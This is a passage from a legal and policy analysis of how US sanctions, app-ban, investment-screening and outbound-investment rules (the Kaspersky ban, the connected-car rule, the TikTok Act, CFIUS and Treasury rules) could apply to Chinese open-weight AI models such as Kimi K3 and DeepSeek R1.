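The bureau's next reason was access to data. Kaspersky's software had access to everything on a user's machine, and users' computers also sent information about suspicious files to the company's cloud service, Kaspersky Security Network. The company chose which signs of a threat triggered these reports and could change those signs daily. The bureau feared that Russia could use them to search for particular documents.

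The last reason was the risk of malicious or withheld updates. The bureau added that Russia might not need to tamper with the software. Kaspersky knew which devices ran which programs and often learned of flaws in those programs before the public did, and it could pass this information to hackers.

Kaspersky answered that it had safeguards against malicious code and that its staff in Russia saw only data they could not trace to a person. The bureau replied that these were internal policies, which the company's leaders could change. Kaspersky also offered to change its American operations and staffing and add technical controls, but the bureau found that employees in Russia would still have access.

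Commerce's published reasons for the prohibition concern what Russia could do with Kaspersky's software. They include no example of Russia having done it, and Commerce did not claim that the software worked badly. It accepted that a product might protect each customer and still endanger the country. Its detailed response to Kaspersky's arguments is in a confidential appendix.

### How the ban worked

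The ban on updates took effect on September 29, 2024, ten weeks after the ban on new sales, so customers had time to replace the software. It also stopped Kaspersky from operating Kaspersky Security Network on Americans' computers.

The determination also covered products that contained Kaspersky code but were sold under another company's name. The bureau considered these especially risky because users might not know they were running Kaspersky code. From September 29, Americans could no longer resell the software, build it into other products or license it for those purposes. The ban applied to cybersecurity products that Kaspersky had made "in whole or in part".

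Customers could still legally run the software they had, and Kaspersky could still sell training, threat reports and consulting that were purely informational or educational.

Kaspersky announced that it would begin winding down its American operations on July 20 because the business was no longer viable, the trade-law blog International Trade Insights reported. The Treasury Department sanctioned twelve of its executives. In September, many American customers found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself from their computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had told customers that UltraAV would take over their protection, but some had not expected the switch to happen automatically. The switch was apparently harmless, but a company that can replace a program on its customers' machines could also install something malicious, which is the power that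 had worried Commerce. Moonshot does not have this power over a downloaded copy of K3.

### A rule for a whole category: connected cars

A determination like Kaspersky's covers one supplier. Commerce can also write a regulation for a type of product, as it did for cars in January 2025. According to Harrell, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned that an adversary could shut down or take control of all its vehicles on American roads at once. The concern was again a supplier's continuing access to a product after the sale.

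The rule covers hardware and software that connect a passenger car to outside networks, and software that drives the car without constant human supervision. Carmakers may not import or sell cars containing such software if a company with a sufficient tie to China or Russia designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the main hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers with such ties to China or Russia also may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars built there.

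Commerce makes carmakers and hardware importers check their own supply chains and submit declarations of conformity, rather than investigating each supplier itself. The section headings in Counsel Stack's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* show that the system also includes general and specific authorisations, advisory opinions and third-party verification. Commerce first asked for comments in March 2024 and published the final rule in January 2025, much faster than it dealt with Kaspersky. The rule will also cover Chinese suppliers founded after Commerce wrote it.

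The ban exempts open-source software, which Commerce defined as software whose complete human-readable source code is available for anyone to use, study, change and distribute. Open-source projects can have contributors in many countries, and a carmaker would have difficulty tracing them all. A carmaker loses the exemption if it alters open-source code for its own proprietary purposes and does not share the result.

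Commerce also exempts Chinese software from before March 17, 2026, provided that no company with the relevant ties to China or Russia maintains or changes it after that date.

An open-weight model would probably not qualify as open source under this definition. Its weights are not human-readable source code, and K3's licence restricts some commercial uses. But a downloaded model closely resembles the old software that the rule exempts, because the developer cannot alter the user's copy. If Commerce wanted to ban the use of existing copies of K3, it would have to explain why it was treating a model more strictly than the software in a car.

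### Three ways of using Kimi K3

The table applies the ICTS rules to a free download, the kind of hosting agreement K3's licence requires from large hosts, and a copy a user downloaded before any ban.

| Test | Free download, no contract | Hosting agreement with Moonshot | Old copy on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a transaction? | Yes under the rules, as an acquisition | Yes, as licensing and dealing in | Yes under the rules, as use |
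| Does a foreigner have an interest in the property? | Arguable; depends on Moonshot's rights in the file | Yes, through the contract | Arguable; depends on Moonshot's rights in the file |
| Is there a link to a foreign adversary? | Yes, a Beijing company made the model | Yes, a Beijing company made and licenses the model | Yes, a Beijing company made the model |
| Is the risk undue or unacceptable? | Hard to prove, because the developer gets no data and controls no updates | Easier to prove if Moonshot gets customers' data | Hard to prove, because the developer gets no data and controls no updates |
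| Whom could Commerce realistically stop? | The repository | The host | Almost nobody |

Downloading a model before a ban would not exempt its later use. The rules apply to transactions from January 19, 2021 onwards, and BIS treats new activity under an old contract as a new transaction, so a person who downloaded K3 in July 2026 and ran it after a ban would still be "using" it. But the order's list of verbs does not include "holding", although IEEPA's list does, so a person who kept the file on a disk and never ran it would probably not violate a ban that copied the order's wording.

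Risk is the hardest test for Commerce to meet. Commerce's first reason for prohibiting Kaspersky applies equally to Moonshot, because Chinese law also requires companies to assist the intelligence services. The other two reasons depended on Kaspersky's access to its customers' machines, which Moonshot does not have. The remaining risk is that behaviour was planted in the model before publication. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike has reported finding an example of this.

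The likelihood of harm also matters under the rules. Harrell checked a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found none that clearly involved Beijing using a major international Chinese technology company. He adds that governments keep some details secret, and that Beijing may prefer to wait until Chinese products are deeply embedded and hard to remove. The second point is serious for models that companies are building into their products, but it concerns future harm, and a court might want more evidence.

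### Is a free download a transaction?

The government can point out that IEEPA lists acquisition, importation and use, none of which implies payment. BIS considered and rejected a definition that would have required a financial transaction. Law360 concluded that even free services and transfers of technology between partners can fall under the rules.

An American user often downloads the weights from Hugging Face, an American company, without Moonshot's involvement. The government can still argue that the rules apply, because they cover technology based on who developed it as well as who delivered it. The Kaspersky ban covered the company's American resellers for the same reason.

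A challenger would do better to dispute that a foreigner has an interest in the weights. IEEPA lets the President regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and Kaspersky's Russian parent plainly had one, because it owned the intellectual property and licensed it to users. A Chinese developer's rights in a published weight file are less certain. American law has not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are produced by an automated training process. DeepSeek also released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so it may have almost no interest left.

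BIS would answer that any interest is enough. But that is the agency's interpretation of a statute, and since 2024 courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. Moonshot's licence would help the government, because it requires Google to get Moonshot's permission before selling K3, and it would be hard for Moonshot to deny that this gives it an interest in K3.

The other strong objection is that weights are information. Congress excluded information and informational materials from IEEPA's import and export powers in the Berman amendment, and Harrell thinks a court might therefore treat a free download as exempt. BIS's refusal to exempt public-domain information does not settle this question, because an agency cannot remove an exemption that Congress wrote. Commerce also did not prohibit Kaspersky's purely informational services. A model that writes code and runs other programs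 is harder to call purely informational than a training course, but the downloaded file does neither until the user runs it.

The hosting agreement avoids most of these difficulties. Interconnected argues that a signed contract makes it hard to claim there is no transaction. Executive Order 13873 expressly covers a foreigner's interest in a contract to provide technology.

### The proposal to bar hosting

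*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a writer who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes using the ICTS rules against American companies that host Chinese models or pass customers' requests to Chinese developers' services. Under this proposal, Commerce could follow the Kaspersky case and designate particular developers, such as Moonshot, because of ties to Chinese security services. Or it could follow the connected-car rule and define a category of models, using test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

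The writer accepts that a prohibition cannot recall downloaded weights, and would apply testing standards mainly to cloud hosts, programming platforms and software vendors. The writer also argues that critical uses such as defence are hard to separate from ordinary ones, because code that a start-up writes with a Chinese model may later end up with a defence contractor. Cursor and Windsurf, two popular programming tools, have already included models from Zhipu.

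The Kaspersky precedent fits the proposal much better for companies that pass requests to Moonshot's own service than for American hosts that run K3 on their own servers. The first group sends its customers' text to a Chinese company, which can also change the model or withhold it at any time. These risks are close to those Commerce found in Kaspersky's software. An American host prevents all of them. The Kaspersky determination depended on the failure of the proposed safeguards to cut off staff in Russia, but an American host cuts off staff in China as soon as it loads the model weights on its own machines.

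A ban on hosting alone could increase the danger, because customers without powerful servers might turn to Moonshot's Chinese service or to a host abroad. Commerce would therefore have to restrict Moonshot's service at the same time, and it would have less power over foreign hosts than over American ones.

Commerce could also permit hosting on conditions, because the order lets the Secretary approve an otherwise prohibited transaction if the parties reduce the risk. It could require hosts to withhold customers' text and usage records from Moonshot, test each new version before offering it, and tell customers which model they are using. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft's documentation currently leaves customers to evaluate the safety of models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, so a testing condition would change at least one large company's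 practice. Imposing conditions would also avoid the objection that Commerce had banned hosting without trying anything milder. However, the tests could still miss a planted behaviour.

In late 2025, four Republican House committee chairmen urged Commerce to investigate several companies under the ICTS rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs. A prohibition on hosting would be much more vulnerable in court if Commerce issued it before publishing evidence, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also calls for testing before a prohibition.

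Moonshot could not stop its model from circulating, but it would lose American hosting revenue if Commerce prohibited its agreements. If the order covered distribution, Hugging Face would have to delete the weights, and Commerce would then face the strongest version of the argument about information. Cloud hosts would be the easiest to stop, and they could face the largest penalties because penalties can rise with the value of the deal. If the order covered use, a user who ran an old copy could be in violation, though Commerce spared Kaspersky's users and would have trouble finding K3's users. The words "in whole or in part" in an order could extend a ban to derivatives such as Anysphere's Composer 2 or Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, although an American company finished each of them.

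## Banning an app: TikTok and DeepSeek

Under the ICTS rules, Commerce must investigate a supplier and consider its objections before prohibiting its products. Congress avoided these steps with TikTok by naming the company in a statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA). The law passed in April 2024, more than three years after federal courts blocked President Trump's 2020 restrictions on the app. According to *House Report 118-417*, the United States had restricted foreign ownership of media outlets for over a century, but no law dealt with an app company under a foreign adversary's control.

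### What the Act prohibits

The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies to companies that help an app reach its American users. An app store or other marketplace may not distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application". A hosting company may not provide servers, file storage or similar services that enable this. It does not require internet providers to block anything, and it does not authorise penalties against individual users.

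ByteDance and TikTok fall under the Act by name, along with their subsidiaries under foreign adversary control. It covers any website or application they operate. For another company, the President must find that it presents a significant threat to national security, after a public notice and a report to Congress at least 30 days beforehand. The company must also meet these conditions:

- It operates a website, a desktop or mobile application, or an augmented-reality application.
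- Users can create an account or profile to generate, share and view text, images, videos or similar content.
- The service had more than one million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the President's finding.
- Users can produce or distribute content that other users can view.
- A foreign adversary controls the company, which means that the company is based in the adversary's territory, that people or companies based there own at least 20% of it, or that they direct it.

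Services that mainly carry product, business or travel reviews are exempt. As far as the public record shows, no President has designated any company other than those Congress named.

An app store or host that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. For TikTok's 170 million users, the maximum would be $850 billion, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Apple and Google's parent company.

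The owner can end the prohibition by selling. The President must find that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends content or an agreement to share data. The owner has 270 days to sell, and the President may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that the parties have made significant progress and signed binding agreements.

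### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of TikTok users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An appeals court rejected the challenge in December 2024. The Supreme Court did the same on January 17, 2025, two days before the prohibition was due to take effect, and no justice dissented.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and then had to choose how strictly to review the law. Courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its message, but they are more lenient when the law has another purpose. The government's main reason was to keep China from collecting Americans' personal data, which is unrelated to what anyone says on TikTok. The Act therefore only had to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

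The evidence on data was strong. TikTok could collect users' locations, private messages and phone contacts, including information about people who had never used the app. Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over this data. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand it because China had better ways to get such information. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment about a future risk and did not require proof that China had ever demanded the data.

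TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court held that Congress did not have to choose the mildest measure that might work. The government had told the Court that ByteDance refused to stop sending American data to China to train the algorithm, and that any promise would be hard to monitor.

The government's other reason was that China could secretly change what Americans saw. The Court did not rule on whether this reason was acceptable, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the Act over the data concern alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, rejected the manipulation argument, writing that "covert content manipulation" could also be described as "editorial discretion".

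The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need a separate inquiry, so the case is a weak precedent for banning model weights. The argument about data collection would fail for a model that Americans run on their own machines. A ban based on political slant would be even harder to defend, because it would target what a model says. The government could argue that insecure code or susceptibility to hijacking has nothing to do with speech, but it would have to show that the banned models were worse than those it allowed. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 would make that difficult.

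### The shutdown and the sale

The outgoing Biden administration left enforcement of the ban to the Trump administration. TikTok shut down its American service late on January 18, 2025, and restored it the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) notes that the shutdown was too short for many users to miss the app.

Apple and Google were more cautious. They had removed TikTok from their app stores, and they didn't restore it when Trump ordered the Justice Department on January 20 not to enforce the Act. The order could not repeal the statute, and a later administration might have sued for the penalties. The app returned to both stores on February 13, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the companies that they would not be liable.

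Trump put off enforcement five times. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) of September 25 made the last delay and approved a plan for a sale. The new owners completed the deal on January 22, 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the American joint venture, just under the Act's limit of 20%. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates, would each hold 15%. Apart from the change in ownership, the arrangement largely follows Project Texas, an earlier plan that the government had rejected. Under that plan, ByteDance would have stored American data in the United States and let officials examine its code.

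It is doubtful that the deal meets the Act's other requirement, which concerns operational relationships. Companies owned by ByteDance still run TikTok's American e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) described the algorithm's ownership as unclear. Two software engineers who hold shares in Alphabet and Meta sued in March 2026, claiming that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*.

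The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether the sale was lawful. It argues that the investors sued after the Act's 90-day deadline and that a fall in the value of their shares does not entitle them to sue. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the court left these questions in July to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still open in November. If the court agrees that the investors have no right to sue, it may be hard for anyone to challenge a President who declines to enforce the Act.

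### Would the Act cover an AI model?

An AI developer can offer a chatbot app, sell access through an API, or publish weights. The table compares each option with PAFACA's conditions for companies the law does not name.

| Condition | Chatbot app | Model API | Weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company operates a website or application | Yes | Arguable, because other programs call an API, though customers sign up on a website | No, because whoever runs the file operates it |
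| Users have accounts to generate, share and view content | Yes, if they can share conversations | Customers have accounts but usually cannot share content through them | No |
| More than one million monthly active users | Yes, for a popular app | Uncertain, because one customer may serve many people | Nobody can count them |
| Users can view each other's content | Only if the app has a sharing feature | No | No |
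| A foreign adversary controls the company | Yes, for a Chinese developer | Yes, for a Chinese developer | Yes for a Chinese developer, but not for an American who runs the file |

Congress wrote the Act's conditions with social media in mind. A chatbot company could meet all of them if users can publish conversations through a link, but not if conversations stay private, because one condition requires that users be able to view other users' content. A Chinese developer could therefore probably avoid the Act by removing the sharing feature, even though private conversations may contain more sensitive data than public videos.

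However, the conditions apply to the company, and a designation would cover every website and application the company operates. If the President designated DeepSeek because of its chatbot, the order would also cover the website where programmers sign up for its API. ByteDance would not have to meet the conditions because Congress named it in the Act, so the Act would apply to Doubao, its Chinese chatbot, if ByteDance offered it to Americans.

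ByteDance has also published open-weight models under the name Seed-OSS. The Act would not stop Hugging Face from offering them because they are not applications that ByteDance operates. The government's best counterargument would rest on the Act's ban on distributing an application's source code, which the Act defines broadly enough to include "functional content". If a designated chatbot ran on a published model, the government could call the weights part of the chatbot's source code. But the ban covers only marketplaces through which users can get or update the application itself, and users cannot get DeepSeek's app from a page that offers only its weights.

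A product that an American company builds on Chinese weights fits the Act's definition even less well. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. DeepSeek had no role in operating that version.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek offered the same model as an app and as a file, so regulators' response in 2025 shows how differently they could act against each. It released the model, R1, on January 20, 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Data-protection authorities in three countries soon objected to the app.

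Italy was the first to act. On January 28 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered two DeepSeek companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy and opened an investigation.

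The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still reach the website. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* explains that the Garante relied on this access to find that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy, which brought it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China. DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

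South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and, on the commission's advice, suspended new downloads in mid-February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. It stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores on April 28. The suspension lasted only about ten weeks because the commission had asked for changes that DeepSeek could make.

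Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its app from German app stores or to protect the data it sent to China as the GDPR requires. DeepSeek did neither, and on June 27 Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires platforms to consider such reports but lets them decide what to do, and neither company seems to have removed the app in response.

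None of the three authorities ordered anyone to take down the weights. R1 remained on Hugging Face, and datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, noted that DeepSeek's model and code were free to use and modify. The week of Italy's order, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own clouds. A company in Milan could therefore lose access to DeepSeek's service and still use the same model from an American host.

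This evidence does not show whether a government could have restricted the weights, because these authorities did not try. Their job was to protect personal data, and a person who runs R1 at home sends DeepSeek none. The measures did affect people who relied on the app, because the full model has 671 billion weights, too many for an ordinary computer. They could use R1 through another host or run a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, but either took more effort than opening an app.

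European authorities might be able to act against a weight file itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from the weights, the GDPR might apply to anyone who distributes or runs them. But American developers also train on text from the web, so their models would be at risk under the same argument.

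*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that American officials also acted against DeepSeek in October 2026, with an order that covered government systems but not personal use.

### Could repositories get the duties of app stores?

Congress could amend PAFACA to cover model weights and order repositories to remove files from designated developers. Hugging Face would probably comply, since Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for weeks even though the President had promised not to penalize them. Most casual users would not look for another source. But several parts of the Act would work badly for weights.

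An app store controls access to software more tightly than a model repository does. Most iPhone owners can install apps only from Apple's store, while anyone can download a weight file from ModelScope in China or get a copy from a colleague. A lasting ban would also have made TikTok less useful on phones that already had it, but a model that had already been downloaded would work as before.

A 270-day notice period like TikTok's would defeat much of the purpose of banning model weights, because everyone who wanted the model would have nine months to save a copy. For TikTok, the period gave ByteDance time to find a buyer, and users gained little by downloading the app early. As with an ICTS review, most users of a model might also have moved on to a newer one by the time the ban began. Congress would have to make a ban on weights take effect immediately, which would leave companies no time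 to replace the model in their products.

The penalty would be hard to calculate as well. Anyone can download most public models from Hugging Face without an account, so the company may not know how many Americans have a particular file. A court would also have to decide whether to count people who downloaded a derivative. If 10,000 Americans downloaded a banned model, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

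The biggest difference is in what a sale, PAFACA's alternative to a ban, would accomplish. A sale of TikTok could change who handles Americans' data and who controls the algorithm, but a sale of Moonshot would change nothing in the copies of K3 that Americans already have. Those copies are already independent of Moonshot in one respect, because an American host that runs K3 without a contract has no operational relationship with the company. The hosting agreements that Moonshot wants would create one, especially if they gave it customers' data. A version of PAFACA for models could target those agreements without restricting the weights, but Commerce can probably do that already under the ICTS rules.

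### The bill to ban Chinese AI outright

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban on January 29, 2025, the day before Italy's order. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have prohibited the import of AI technology and intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also have prohibited American exports of AI to China, joint research and some investment.

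The bill had no user threshold and did not require accounts or shared content, so it would have applied to a downloaded file much more clearly than PAFACA does. It would also have applied to the person who downloaded the file. Wilful violations could have carried the export control act's criminal penalties, including prison. A student who downloaded R1 for a class project might have committed a crime, but someone who already had a copy before the ban would not have imported anything.

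The bill was also unclear about derivatives. A prosecutor could have argued that even Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 contained Chinese intellectual property. The bill went no further than the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

PAFACA can therefore heavily restrict a developer that runs a popular app with shared content, but it does not stop that developer from publishing weights. Repositories can keep offering the weights, because the Act covers repositories only when they distribute an application. Cloud hosts may not host a designated company's app for American users, but they can offer its published model through their own service. Users face no penalty, even for using a banned app. The Act does not cover makers of derivative models unless a foreign adversary controls them too.

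## Screening investments in companies that make or use models

Before Congress wrote PAFACA, President Trump tried to separate TikTok from ByteDance by reversing a purchase. He acted on the advice of CFIUS, the Treasury-led committee of federal agencies that screens foreign investment. Through investment screening, the government can intervene in a company's internal operations, but only when a foreign investor buys into the company.

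### What CFIUS can review and impose

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it (Massey 2025, *AI Foundation Models and National Security*).

Smaller stakes count only if the business has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Even then, they count only if the investor gains access to non-public technical information, board rights or a role in important decisions, according to Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

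Most filings are voluntary, but companies often file because clearance generally protects a deal from later review. Without a filing, CFIUS can review the deal years afterwards. The committee weighs the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the business and the consequences for national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, as it did for about 9% of the full notices it reviewed in 2024.

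The President can block a deal or reverse one that has already closed. In July 2025 the government ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems within 120 days and prohibited Suirui's staff from accessing Jupiter's non-public code in the meantime. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's findings, but a federal appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that companies must be able to see and respond to the unclassified evidence.

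### The order on Musical.ly

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS apparently did not review the purchase before it closed, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020). The President prohibited the purchase on August 14, 2020, almost three years after it closed.

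His order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (Federal Register, 2020), gave ByteDance 90 days to sell all the assets that supported TikTok's American operation, wherever they were. ByteDance also had to give up data from American users and certify that it had destroyed every copy. Until the sale, CFIUS could inspect the company's premises, books and information systems and interview its staff. It could also object to any buyer.

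TikTok and ByteDance (2020) challenged the order in court that November, complaining that CFIUS had rejected their proposed safeguards and cut its review short. The Biden administration later had the case paused and went back to negotiating. No court ruled on the order, and ByteDance kept control of TikTok's American business until the 2026 sale under PAFACA.

If a Chinese company bought an American AI lab, a similar order could make it give up the lab's unreleased models, training data, servers and customer records. The President could also order it to destroy its copies of the lab's published weights, but the company could download them again.

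### Why a download is not an investment

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 acquires no shares, voting rights or business. Massey makes the same point about open-source software, which people can use without any transaction that investment rules could restrict. A Chinese company that downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss has not invested in OpenAI.

Publishing weights may also weaken CFIUS's power over small stakes in the lab that publishes them. The law defines critical technology largely by reference to export control lists. Published weights are outside the EAR, so they probably do not count as critical technology. Unpublished weights might count if control 4E091 survives. CFIUS might therefore be unable to review a Chinese investor's small stake and board seat in an American lab that publishes all its models, unless the lab had other controlled technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data.

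The data test covers private messages only on services meant for communication between users, so it leaves out messages to a chatbot. Health data and some financial data can still count if the company holds them on more than a million people.

### Where screening has a hold

These difficulties don't arise in a takeover, because CFIUS can review foreign control of any US business. A Chinese owner of Hugging Face could replace files or study download records, and a Chinese owner of a cloud host could read customers' prompts. CFIUS can also review a joint venture if the American partner contributes a business that the foreign partner could control.

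Investment screening can cover investors from countries other than China. For example, the Biden administration made a Saudi Aramco venture capital firm with ties to China sell its shares in an American AI chip start-up backed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

A licence alone rarely gives the licensor control of the licensee. If Moonshot received only a share of a host's revenue from K3, CFIUS would probably have no power over the agreement. It might have that power if Moonshot also took shares in the host, or if the contract let Moonshot appoint the host's managers or veto its major contracts.

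Moonshot could avoid CFIUS by starting its own American hosting company, because the committee reviews purchases of existing businesses, not the creation of new ones. In February 2025 the administration said it would seek more power over new businesses of this kind, especially in AI. The Commerce Department could already use the ICTS rules against Moonshot's service.

### American investment in Chinese developers

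The United States also restricts outbound investment. Since January 2, 2025, Treasury rules at 31 CFR part 850 have required Americans to report some investments in Chinese AI developers and prohibited others. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains that American investors bring management help, contacts and prestige as well as money.

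The rules apply to share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and certain investments through funds. For AI, the result depends on what the Chinese company develops:

| AI system the company develops | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report within 30 days of closing |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
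| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Report within 30 days of closing |
| Designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Report; prohibited if the design is exclusively for such use or the company intends it |
| Any of the above, if the company is on the Entity List | Prohibited |

Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula from the 2025 export rule gives a rough total of

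6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24 operations.

On that estimate, an American fund that invested in Moonshot because of K2 would have had to report the deal but could have gone ahead. A model trained on the same text would trigger a ban on investment if it used more than about 108 billion weights per token. For Zhipu, the calculation is unnecessary above the reporting threshold, because the company is on the Entity List and any covered investment in it is therefore prohibited.

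These tests depend on how a company trains its models and what it intends them for, so they treat an investment in a lab that publishes its weights like any other. This makes sense for investment rules, because the money helps the lab build its next model even if anyone can already download its last one.

### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Under the Treasury rules, a Chinese company can count as a developer without training a model from scratch. The rules also cover "substantive modification" of someone else's model, which includes improving its performance, giving it a new purpose or removing its safeguards. A company that builds an app on an unchanged model does not count as developing it.

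Fine-tuning a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use is also exempt in most cases. The exemption does not cover military, intelligence or surveillance work, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. A Chinese start-up that retrains Meta's Llama and sells the result would not qualify. The compute threshold refers to the operations used to train the system, which suggests that Meta's original training could count towards the start-up's total.

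The U.S. Treasury Department does not ordinarily treat a licensing arrangement as a joint venture, which it describes as two parties contributing capital or assets and sharing profits and losses. Microsoft could therefore pay Moonshot to license K3 without making a covered investment. If the two companies put money into a new business to train a model and shared its profits and losses, the rules would apply.

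The rules exempt many purchases of publicly traded shares, and Treasury issued more guidance on this exemption in December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). An American may therefore be able to buy a few Zhipu shares on the Hong Kong exchange even though a private investment in the company would be illegal. Treasury has also acknowledged that investors from other countries can replace American ones.

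Congress gave the programme a firmer basis in statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered. It also lets Treasury add technologies, according to Pillsbury. Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to write the new rules, and the existing ones apply until then, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

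### Manus and two governments

Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, and Treasury asked whether the new rules covered it. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that Benchmark's lawyers argued Manus was a "wrapper" around other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and that it was not technically based in China because its parent was a Cayman Islands company.

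The argument about location is weak because the rules cover a company with its headquarters or main place of business in China, and any company at least half owned by Chinese persons, wherever it is registered. Manus's developer had offices in Beijing and Wuhan at the time.

The wrapper argument is better, because building a product on Claude does not amount to developing Claude. But Manus also fine-tuned some of its models for a commercial product. If that work substantively changed a model above the reporting threshold, Benchmark probably should have reported the investment. Treasury has not announced a finding.

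Manus moved to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China. In December 2025 Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. American rules would probably have allowed the purchase even if Manus had still counted as Chinese, because they exempt buyouts that end Chinese ownership.

China's government began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus soon after it was announced, and blocked the deal on national security grounds the following spring. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

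In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data dating from December 29, the day Meta bought it, onwards. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that those users had until August 23 to back up their data. The founders have since regained control, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) says it is not yet settled who the future shareholders will be.

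Meta had said the purchase complied fully with the law, but it had a strong reason to obey Beijing because Chinese advertisers provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Moving a company's headquarters to Singapore evidently did not put it out of China's reach.

The reversal could separate the companies' systems and shares but not remove what Meta's engineers had learned from Manus. It also did not affect published models, so Meta could keep using the several that Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had released before the company became famous.

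### Britain's rules on assets

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers purchases of assets as well as companies. A minister can call in a deal that gives somebody control of "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, if these are used in connection with activities or customers in Britain. The Act's examples include software, source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Acquiring a right to use the asset counts as gaining control, so a licence can be enough.

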